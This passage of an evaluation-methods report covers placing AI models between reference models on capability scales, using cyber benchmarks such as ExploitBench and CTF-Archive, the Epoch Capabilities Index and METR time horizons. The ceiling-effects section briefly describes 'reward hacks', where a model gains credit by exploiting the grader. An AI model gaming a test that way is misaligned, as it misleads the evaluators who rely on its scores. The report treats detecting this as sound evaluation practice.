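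The model may be better at hacking puzzles than at building exploits for a hardened browser. Solutions to some of the puzzles could also have been in its training data. The type of budget could matter too, because CAISI limited CTF-Archive runs by tokens and ExploitBench runs by messages. Lee and Brumley found that output tokens per turn varied about threefold between models. A model that writes little per turn gets more turns from a token budget, while a message limit favours a model that gets more done in each turn.

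Another difference is that CAISI ran ExploitBench with automatic nudges, such as a reminder to submit work for grading. In Lee and Brumley's tests, similar nudges raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the engine from 13 to 22, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8. With GLM 5.1 and Mythos Preview as the references, the nudges move GPT-5.5's position on that tier from 0.41 ± 0.12 to 0.56 ± 0.11. This change is within the margin of error, but it suggests that CAISI's two results for GPT-5.5 would have been even further apart without nudges.

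Averaging the two positions would hide the problem, because the result wouldn't describe how GPT-5.5 did on either test. A simple average puts GPT-5.5 at about 0.9. Giving more weight to the more precise result lowers the average to 0.60, mostly because the ExploitBench errors are too small.

Evaluators should instead report both positions and use the one that is relevant to the decision. If a threshold concerns exploit development, ExploitBench is the better guide. If it concerns cyberattack in general and lies between 0.58 and 1.21, the cautious reading is that the model may have crossed it, at least until more tests explain the difference.

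### How many tasks a placement needs

When a model attempts each of N tasks once, its score carries at most N/4 units of information, so its standard error is at least 2/√N logits. That minimum is 0.31 logits (about 54 CAISI points) for 41 tasks and 0.12 logits (about 21 points) for 285. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

A new model's position between two references is less certain than its score alone, because the references' scores have errors too. The figures below are for a new model that solves half the tasks and is exactly midway between its neighbouring references, when all tasks are equally difficult and each model attempts each task once. The gaps between the references are the two spacings worked out earlier, for ladders with two informative references per task and with one.

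| Tasks | Gap between references, in CAISI points | Error in f | Error in CAISI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 241 | 0.28 | 68 |
| 41 | 482 | 0.15 | 72 |
| 285 | 241 | 0.11 | 26 |
| 285 | 482 | 0.06 | 27 |

Moving the references further apart makes the new model's position, f, look more precise, but the error in points hardly changes. A position of 0.50 ± 0.06 on a sparse ladder is no better than 0.50 ± 0.11 on a dense one. Evaluators should also report the error in points or logits, so that readers don't mistake a wide gap for a precise test.

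With 41 tasks and the closer spacing, a 95% interval for the midway model would run from about −0.05 to 1.05, which covers the whole gap between the two references. A test of that size can identify which two references the model falls between, but not much more, unless partial credit adds real information.

Running the references more often helps only a little. If the errors in all three models' scores are equal and the new model is midway between the references, removing the references' errors completely would lower the error in f by 18%. Repeated attempts by the new model also help less than new tasks. Lee and Brumley found that for flaws where at least one attempt gained control inside the engine, about 60–80% of attempts did. Three attempts at each of 41 flaws therefore give much less information than single attempts at 123 different flaws, because the model may be unusually good or bad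 at those 41.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a public example of the fourth method, fitted to benchmark averages instead of individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives its formula:

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b])

C_m is the capability of model m, which is its ECI score. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

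Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its own difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range. Because an ECI point corresponds to 0.08 logits on WeirdML and 0.21 on ARC-AGI, no single factor can convert ECI points to CAISI points.

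Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 0.1 and 0.9, after rescaling benchmarks to run from 0 to 1. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, even those outside that range. Before fitting, Epoch AI moves any score below 0.001 or above 0.999 to those limits, because it models scores with a beta distribution, a probability curve that can't produce exactly 0 or 1. Each of the four models in the worked example has five scores between 0.1 and 0.9 across the nine benchmarks CAISI lists, but only two of the five are for cyber, so the same rule would exclude all four models from a cyber index based on that table alone.

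The Bayesian fit starts from weak assumptions about each unknown and uses the scores to produce thousands of "draws", each a complete set of plausible capabilities, difficulties and slopes. The statistical model also estimates each benchmark's noise and assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. The published score is the average over the draws. The 90% credible interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile, so if the statistical model is right, there is a 90% chance the true value lies inside it.

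The draws have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI shifts and stretches each one until Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. That makes the ECI a rescaled version of f:

ECI = 130 + 20f

Here f is the model's position between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, calculated from the fitted capabilities. These are some of the scores Epoch AI used in an analysis of the index as it stood on September 1, 2026:

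| Model | ECI | 90% interval | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 113.6 | 106.0–117.5 | −0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | none | 0 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | none | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 | 1.10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 | 1.43 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 1.62 |

These intervals come from bootstrapping, an older method that estimates uncertainty by refitting to resampled data, in this case 500 samples. The anchors have no interval under either method.

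Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 show no uncertainty because every draw gives them ECI scores of exactly 130 and 150. We don't know their capabilities any better than those of similar models, and the uncertainty about them shows up in the other models' scores instead. Suppose one draw has Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0, GPT-5 at 2 and Claude Fable 5 at 3.25, in arbitrary units. Claude Fable 5's ECI is then 162.5. If another draw has GPT-5 at 2.1 and the other two unchanged, GPT-5's ECI is still 150, but Claude Fable 5's falls to 161.0.

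The effect grows with distance from the anchors, which is one reason the intervals for Llama 2-70B and Claude Fable 5 are wider than the one for o1. Different anchors would shift the uncertainty to other models without reducing it. The same will be true of any ladder that fixes the positions of its references, so its publisher should also release the draws, or at least the errors in those positions before they were fixed.

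Readers also can't use overlap between two models' intervals to tell whether the models differ. The intervals of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both include error from the references, and much of that error cancels when we subtract one model's position from the other's. The right method is to calculate the difference in every draw and look at its spread. The same cancellation happens in the simpler formula. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 is 0.07 above Opus 4.8, and the error on that difference is 0.05 if we treat the two positions as independent but 0.04 if we allow for the shared references.

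Like CAISI's scores, ECI values mean nothing in isolation, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns, but comparing them with those of known models makes them easier to interpret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes o1-mini as half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4, which is f = 0.5 with those two models as references. More recently, Epoch AI said that an average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models was similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

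The ECI is less suitable for placing a model on a hazard ladder. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are less than one ECI point apart, yet GPT-5.5's odds of success on CTF-Archive are 2.5 times those of Opus 4.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges another drawback of using benchmark averages: splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the results are the same. Evaluators who have results for individual tasks should use them.

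### What readers need to redo the placement

Most of what a reader needs is already in a published reporting standard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They expect that extending the standard to other fields, such as cyber, would be fairly simple. STREAM concerns how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, and it doesn't cover placement on a ladder. A placement needs these items:

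| What to report | Why the placement depends on it | In STREAM? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks, and how the evaluator chose any subset | It limits the precision, and an unusually hard subset lowers scores | Yes |
| Scoring rule, including partial credit | It determines whether the score is a success rate | Yes |
| Exact model version and active safeguards | A different version or a refusal changes the score | Yes |
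| Prompts, tools, sampling settings and budget | They can move some models more than others | Yes |
| Score, uncertainty and number of runs | They go into the error formula | Yes |
| The references' scores on the same tasks, their positions on the scale and the version of the scale | They supply a and b | No |
| Placement method, and how the evaluator combined the errors | Different methods give different positions | No |
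| Every model's result on every task | Fitting the whole model and resampling both require it | No |

The scoring rule has to specify whether a result is the average of several attempts or the best of them. In their main results, Lee and Brumley count a flag if any of three attempts captured it, whereas CAISI seems to average over attempts, judging by its errors. If a new model succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 87.5% chance of at least one success in three. Comparing that figure with a reference's average would make the new model look 338 CAISI points too strong.

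A report should also state what its uncertainty figures represent. CAISI doesn't define the ± in its results table. The values are probably standard errors, because the charts of the same results use standard errors and the CTF-Archive figures equal those we would expect from 285 tasks. A reader who took them for 95% intervals, which CAISI used for its capability scores in May, would think the placements twice as precise as they are. STREAM calls for the confidence level to be reported with every confidence interval.

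Developers have often left out such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three fully described how the developer had elicited the model's abilities. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for a virology troubleshooting test that all three included. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM came out, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed.

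The answer format can also affect where a new model is placed. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which models must identify every correct answer. In that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, though the question sets also differed slightly. If o1 were a reference, o3 would be level with it in the first format and about 66 CAISI points above it in the second, so readers would need to know the format to tell which placement to expect.

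Secret tasks are the main obstacle to publishing results for every task, but evaluators can replace each task's name with an arbitrary number and publish only whether each model solved it. Anyone could then refit the scale or resample the tasks without seeing the questions. If even the settings are sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold details from the public if they share them with an independent party, such as a government institute, that confirms this in the report. That party could also recalculate the new model's placement on the ladder.

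## Results at the floor, at the ceiling and above every reference

Evaluators can't place a new model between two references if it scores near zero, near full marks or above every reference. They should then work out whether the tasks are too hard or too easy, or whether the model is stronger than the whole ladder on tasks that still separate models well. If the model is above the ladder and a safety decision depends on the result, they should report the minimum amount by which it exceeds the top reference and treat any higher threshold as reached until harder tests show otherwise.

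### Telling the faults apart

The new model's score isn't enough to identify the fault. A score of 95% could mean that the tasks are easy for every model or that this model is exceptional. The references' scores on the same tasks usually settle it:

| New model's score | References' scores | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | References of similar strength are also near 0% | Tasks too hard | Give credit for partial progress, or add easier tasks |
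| Near 100% | The top reference is also near 100% | Tasks too easy | Add harder tasks |
| From 20% to 80%, clearly above the top reference | Spread out | Model above the ladder | Report a lower bound and look for a stronger reference |

"Clearly above" means by more than the margin of error, so GPT-5.5's small lead over Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive wouldn't count.

A new model can outscore every reference on tasks that are also too easy for it. If the top reference scores 50% and the new model scores 98%, for example, evaluators need both harder tasks and a stronger reference.

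A zero can also come from a faulty run. If the new model solves none of the tasks while a much weaker reference solves 30% of them, evaluators should check the run records for refusals and other faults before they attribute the zero to the tasks.

If the standard error of the new model's position is much above 0.4 logits (70 CAISI points), the tasks don't suit the model, wherever the references are. Epoch AI's requirement that a model have at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 is a rougher version of the same check.

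### Zero out of 41

The July 2026 joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI includes a clear floor effect on ExploitBench. The benchmark's most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on 0 of 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20.

A score of zero doesn't prove that the model can never do it. If its true chance of success on each flaw is p, the chance of 41 failures in a row is (1 − p)^41. Setting that equal to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

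p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) = 0.070

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 7%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 30 similar flaws would have an 89% chance of getting at least one working exploit. The calculation assumes that the 41 flaws are a random sample of those an attacker might try.

The 7% upper bound on Kimi K3's success rate also limits how capable it could be. That bound is −2.58 logits, and the most capable models' average of 20 in 41 is −0.05. If the flaws are equally hard, Kimi K3 is therefore at least 2.5 logits (about 440 CAISI points) below those models, ignoring the error in their average. The result doesn't limit how weak Kimi K3 could be, because a far weaker model would also score zero.

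Partial-progress scoring recovers much of the missing information. Suppose a model achieves the final outcome 2% of the time and an intermediate milestone 30% of the time. With 41 tasks, scoring the final outcome gives 0.8 units of information and a standard error of 194 points, while scoring the milestone gives 8.6 units and a standard error of 59 points. Evaluators would need about 440 tasks to get the same precision from the final outcome alone.

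In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 captured 32% of ExploitBench's flags and GLM-5.2 captured 24%, a gap of about 69 CAISI points. Leaving out the two flags that nearly every model gets widens the gap to 111 points. In CAISI's separate assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the same benchmark, 26 CAISI points below its result in the joint assessment. That difference is more than a third of the 69-point gap between the two models, so evaluators should compare models within one round of testing where they can.

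The simulated corporate network shows the same benefit. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%. The average number of steps reached is more informative. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. The best of those US models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

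Evaluators shouldn't convert a score such as 17 out of 32 steps into logits, because the steps in a chain aren't separate tasks. A model that gets stuck at step 12 never attempts step 13, even if it could do it. Evaluators could learn more by starting some runs partway along the chain, with the access the model would have gained by then. They should also publish the result for the severe outcome, with its upper bound, next to the partial score, because that outcome matters most for safety.

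Kimi K3's confidence interval on the cyber scale was wide because it was based on ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot AI, the model's developer, hosted it limited which tests the institutes could run. Adding the 285 CTF-Archive challenges could have cut the standard error from at least 54 points to about 19.

Even the wider interval is probably too narrow for cyber capability in general. Kimi K3's performance could vary across kinds of cyber task as much as GPT-5.5's did between ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, and testing it on more exploit-development tasks wouldn't reveal that.

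### A perfect score

Within six weeks, the same benchmark had a ceiling problem. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. If that score covers all 41 flaws, the calculation used for Kimi K3, applied in reverse, puts the true success rate at 93% or higher.

GPT-6 Astra's result has two faults at once. The strongest models in the joint assessment had achieved code execution on about half the flaws, so the tasks still separated models at their level. If the flaws are equally hard, GPT-6 Astra was at least 2.6 logits, or about 460 points, above those models. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and its settings may differ from the institutes'. We can't tell from ExploitBench whether the real lead is 500 points or 1,500.

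Precision falls well before a model reaches 100%. These are the standard errors of a model's position when it attempts equally hard tasks once each:

| Success rate | 41 tasks, in logits | 41 tasks, in CAISI points | 285 tasks, in CAISI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.31 | 54 | 21 |
| 80% | 0.39 | 68 | 26 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 90 | 34 |
| 95% | 0.72 | 124 | 47 |
| 98% | 1.12 | 194 | 73 |

Two models can look equal on an easy test and differ greatly on a harder one. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a Claude Opus model and a Qwen Plus model that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, but were more than 20 percentage points apart on the harder SuperGPQA.

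Small faults in the test also matter more near the ceiling. A score can rise from 90% to 95% because the model is 130 CAISI points more capable, or because the grader wrongly marks one task in twenty as solved. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR staff look for "reward hacks", runs in which a model gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people then review them. Evaluators should also inspect any task that every model fails, because it may be broken. If 5% of the tasks are broken in this way, a model that solves all the others scores only 95%.

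Before writing harder tasks, evaluators should check whether the existing set has enough hard ones. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated question difficulty from 102 models' results, then gave each model the questions most informative at its level. They tested this on copies of six models saved throughout training, checking whether measured capability kept rising. With ten questions per benchmark, the rank correlation between training progress and measured capability was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for an existing way of choosing questions. With 460 questions, it was 0.97 compared with 0.88.

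Choosing questions this way keeps models below the ceiling for longer, but it can't help once a model solves the hardest tasks in the set. Evaluators could then make the tasks harder, for example by leaving the patch out of the prompt in ExploitBench. That would create a new task set, so they would have to run the reference models again.

### Outside the references' range

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when a new model falls outside the range of the references, and whether new tasks can fix this. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, uses nine open-weight reference models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families plus one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

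They built four scales, one each for refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones (over-refusal), following instructions with several constraints, and resisting sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user insists on a wrong answer. For each scale they wrote 500 candidate tasks and had every reference attempt each one 40 times. They kept a task only if at least one reference passed it 20% to 80% of the time, which left between 183 and 416 tasks per scale. They then fitted the one-parameter model and fixed the difficulties.

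To check these scales, they removed each reference in turn and refitted the difficulties with the other eight. The removed model's own position moved by at most 0.082 logits, but the difficulties of individual tasks were less stable. Depending on the scale, the median shift in difficulty was 0.08 to 0.12 logits and the 95th percentile was 0.34 to 0.52 logits. The median shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as chance alone would produce, so a task's measured difficulty depends partly on the choice of reference models. Most of those errors presumably cancel when a placement draws on hundreds of tasks.

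Next they placed five new models from other families: Olmo-3-7B, Granite 4.1 8B, phi-4, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Falcon-H1R-7B. Each model got a quick estimate from an adaptive selection of tasks and a full estimate from all of them. In seven of the 20 combinations of model and scale, the full estimate was outside the references' range. The last two columns give the average gap between quick and full estimates, in logits:

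| Scale | References' range | New models outside it | Gap for models inside | Gap for models outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Over-refusal | −1.27 to 0.81 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Instruction following | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Resisting sycophancy | −2.44 to 2.18 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

The quick estimates were off by the equivalent of 23 to 42 CAISI points inside the range and by up to 129 outside it. Instruction following is the exception, probably because the one model outside the range was only just above it.

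For some models, the quick and full estimates differed by more than the average. On the refusal scale, Falcon-H1R's quick estimate was 1.31 logits higher than its full estimate (4.91 against 3.60). On the sycophancy scale, Phi-4-reasoning-plus had a quick estimate of 1.78, inside the range of the references, but a full estimate of 3.13, well above the top reference. Evaluators who ran only the quick test could have missed that the model was above the ladder. They should therefore run the full task set on any model that might be near or above the top reference.

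The remedy was to add tasks at the new model's level. A search program combined simple requests with features that made them harder, and kept the combinations that the new model passed about half the time. The nine references then attempted each new task 40 times. Because the references' positions were already known, their results fixed the new tasks' difficulty on the old scale. Wang and colleagues completed this for six of the seven combinations, with 47 to 50 usable new tasks in each:

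| Model and scale | Quick estimate | Full estimate | Full estimate with new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R, refusing harmful requests | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.28 |
| phi-4, refusing harmful requests | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, refusing harmful requests | 2.11 | 1.78 | 1.79 |
| Falcon-H1R, over-refusal | −1.81 | −2.20 | −2.22 |
| Falcon-H1R, instruction following | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.76 |
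| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, resisting sycophancy | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.96 |

Three of the full estimates hardly changed, and the other three moved by 0.17 to 0.38 logits. The stated standard errors were only about 0.02 to 0.03, too small to suggest shifts that large. The new tasks also left some uncertainty about the positions, because the results differed by 0.12 to 0.61 logits when Wang and colleagues added them to the quick selection instead of the full set.

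These models were small, and the scales measure behaviour that is easy to test. A high position on the refusal scale only means that a model refuses more often. The errors may be much larger or smaller in tests of cyberattack or biology. But the pattern should still hold, because few tasks are near the level of a model outside the references' range.

### How far new tasks can extend the scale

Adding harder tasks works only while the old references can solve some of them. If every reference fails every new task, any sufficiently high difficulty fits the results. If the new model then solves half of the new tasks, we know that its capability matches their difficulty, but we have only a lower bound for both.

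The distance at which this happens depends on the number of attempts. These figures are for a top reference that attempts 50 equally hard new tasks once each:

| New tasks' distance above the top reference | Chance of solving each task | Chance of failing all 50 | Standard error of their difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 points (1 logit) | 27% | Almost none | 55 points |
| 347 points (2 logits) | 12% | 0.2% | 76 points |
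| 521 points (3 logits) | 4.7% | 9% | 116 points |
| 695 points (4 logits) | 1.8% | 40% | 185 points |

Fifty new tasks can extend the scale by roughly 350 to 500 points above the top reference, and more attempts per task extend it further. On the refusal scale, Falcon-H1R ended up 2.2 logits above the top reference. That reference would pass a task at Falcon-H1R's level only about 10% of the time, but 40 attempts per task still gave it plenty of successes. Cyber tests are far more expensive. At the average of about $10 per attempt assumed earlier, running five references 40 times on each of 50 tasks would cost $100,000.

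If the old references fail every new task, evaluators can't estimate the new tasks' difficulty until they add a stronger model to the ladder, at least temporarily. That model must solve some tasks and fail others in both the old set and the new one. Evaluators can then use its results on the old tasks to place it on the ladder, and its results on the new tasks to estimate their difficulty. The model under test can serve this purpose if it still fails a fair number of old tasks. To reduce the risk of a gap in difficulty between the old and new tasks, evaluators should spread the new tasks over a range that starts just above the top reference's level.

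### Lower bounds and extrapolations

Suppose the top reference solves 57% of 285 equally hard tasks and a new model solves 85%. The simplest report is that the new model is above the top reference, with a lower bound on the gap. In logits the scores are 0.28 and 1.73, so the estimated gap is 1.45 logits, or 252 CAISI points, with a standard error of 36 points. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, or about 194 points.

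METR (2026) published such a report in words. It judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. Readers can't compare that step with the next one without a number.

Evaluators could instead report the estimate of 252 points and flag it as an extrapolation. This gives readers more detail, but it assumes the scale continues unchanged above the last reference. The error also grows above that reference. If all three scores in the placement formula have equal errors, the error in f is twice as large at f = 2 as midway between the references, and three times as large at f = 3.

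Those calculations leave out errors in the scale itself, and results from Wang and colleagues suggest that such errors can make an estimate too high or too low. On the refusal scale, the quick estimate placed Falcon-H1R 3.9 logits above the top reference, but the final estimate, which used all the tasks, old and new, placed it 2.2 logits above. On the sycophancy scale, the quick estimate placed Phi-4-reasoning-plus below the top reference, but the final estimate placed it 0.8 logits above. Evaluators therefore can't correct an extrapolation by always moving it down.

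### A scale tied to human work

METR's time horizon avoids the need for a reference above the new model, because the difficulty of each task comes from how long people take to do it. METR defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve:

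ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, α depends on the model's capability, and β is the drop in logits each time t doubles. The 50% horizon is the time at which the right-hand side is zero, t = 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, α = 6 and β = 1, the horizon is 64 minutes.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that rate continued for a year, the longest horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

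A scale based on human time also has a ceiling, and METR has already run into it. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the interval's width to a task suite that models had nearly saturated. At the November doubling time, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

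Longer tasks help, but they are hard to make. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and by February METR (2026) considered even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

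Open-ended work is also harder to score. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of 27 hours on checkable tasks therefore doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in 27 hours.

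The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis, but that individual horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, a horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 to 28 hours.

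A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. They also see no reason to expect the roughly linear relationship to continue beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in that data. A horizon far above that would be an extrapolation too.

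Human time could still make a ladder easier to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's capability with an item response model, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to horizons calculated by METR's method. Evaluators could run the reference models on human-timed tasks and label each model with an approximate number of hours. They would need to check separately for each hazard that human time predicts AI success, because other studies have found that it predicts success poorly on video understanding and on a broad range of economically useful tasks.

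METR has also piloted a direct comparison between a new model and an older one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and spent eight hours speeding up a script for training a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A task like this has no fixed maximum score, which leaves more room to measure a stronger model's lead. But the pilot covered only one task, and evaluators would need new participants for every model.

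### Choosing a report for a safety decision

If a developer wrongly concludes that its model is below a danger threshold, it may release the model without the safeguards it needs. Wrongly concluding that the model is above the threshold wastes money and delays the release. Suppose the first error is ten times as bad as the second. The developer should then add safeguards whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, even if the best estimate puts the model below the threshold.

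In the example with scores of 57% and 85%, the best estimate was 252 points above the top reference. Sampling error alone leaves a 9% chance that the true distance is more than 300 points, so a threshold at 290 would count as reached. If the extrapolation is also off by 129 points, the worst average miss in Wang and colleagues' study, the true distance could be 381 points.

A lower bound works best for a safety decision, as long as nobody reads it as an estimate. If the bound is above the threshold, the model has reached the threshold. If the bound is below the threshold, evaluators should presume that the model has reached the threshold until they can set an upper limit, which requires tasks as hard as the threshold. A model that fails 41 out of 41 such tasks has at most a 7% chance of success on them, which puts it at least 450 points below the threshold.

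Extrapolations are useful for planning, such as deciding how hard the next tasks should be, but developers shouldn't use them to argue that a model is below a threshold. A time horizon is the better choice when the threshold is in human time, like the eight-hour cyber threshold in METR's sample policy. The decision should then depend on the upper end of the horizon's uncertainty interval. With the same relative uncertainty as Opus 4.6 had in March, a model with an estimated cyber horizon of six hours could have a true horizon of 33 hours, so evaluators couldn't rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

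Developers could object that this rule would make them add expensive safeguards to any model that beat the top reference, even one that was far from dangerous. This would happen often if the top reference were well below the threshold. But a developer could end the presumption by paying for harder tests that its model fails, and it would have little reason to pay for them without the presumption.

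## When the reference set needs changing

Evaluators should decide in advance what will make them change the ladder. A vague rule, such as changing it when it gets out of date, would let them change it whenever a result was inconvenient. A review every three months is a sensible default, with a few events that trigger a change sooner. At the current pace of progress, a top reference stays useful for testing the strongest models for about four months, while lower references can stay for years.

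### Six conditions to check

No evaluator appears to have published trigger values for changing a ladder, so the values here are proposals. Several of them reuse two earlier figures, the 241-point spacing that gives every task two informative references and the 50-point tolerance for a new laboratory.

| Condition | What to measure | Proposed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| New models pass the top reference | The 95% lower bound on each new model's position | Within six months, two models from different developers have bounds above the top reference, or one model has a bound more than 241 points above it |
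| Too few tasks have informative references | The share of current tasks that at least two references solve 20–80% of the time | The share falls by a third from its starting value |
| A reference is about to disappear | Days until its earliest possible retirement | 90 days, or the developer's notice if that comes first |
| A reference's score has drifted | Its results on a rerun of the same tasks | A difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time, and a shift of more than 50 points |
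| Test tasks have leaked into training data | How much better a model does on public tasks than on secret ones, compared with references of similar strength | More than 50 points and more than two standard errors |
| A decision threshold has moved | Distance from the threshold to the nearest reference on each side | More than 241 points on either side |

A single model slightly above the top reference could be a fluke, so it makes sense to wait for a second one. A lead of 241 points justifies a change by itself, because the top reference would then solve only 20% of the tasks that the new model solves half the time. A lead that appears on only one measure may be a false alarm. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 61 on its general index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on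 software engineering* reports that Astra led both models on Epoch's index. For a cyber ladder, evaluators should ignore both indexes and look for the lead on at least two sets of cyber tasks.

The share of tasks with two informative references falls as evaluators replace easy tasks with harder ones. On a five-model ladder, it falls from about half to a third once the tasks are 3.1 logits harder, which takes about nine months at the current pace. Impossible tasks can falsely suggest that the ladder needs a stronger model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 software flaws that models have to exploit to run their own code. Its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this. The rest will look too hard for every reference, however strong, so evaluators should remove them before calculating the share.

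When a reference model is going to be withdrawn, starting the change 90 days ahead leaves time to run a replacement alongside it. Waiting for the developer's notice could leave only two weeks. The model doesn't need replacing if the developer will still run it on request after the public service ends.

Leaks are harder to detect. CAISI found GPT-5.5 ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.42 logits on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 1.51 logits on PortBench, its unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. Relative to GPT-5.5, DeepSeek therefore did about 189 points better on the public test than on the unpublished one, with a standard error of about 56. The gap could come from a leak, or PortBench may simply separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. CAISI's May results show a similar gap, 204 points, for GPT-5.4 mini, which is about as capable as DeepSeek. DeepSeek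 therefore shows no advantage over GPT-5.4 mini on the public test, though both models could have trained on it. If tasks have leaked, evaluators should replace them first. They need to replace a reference only if it came out after the leak and too few clean tasks remain to place it.

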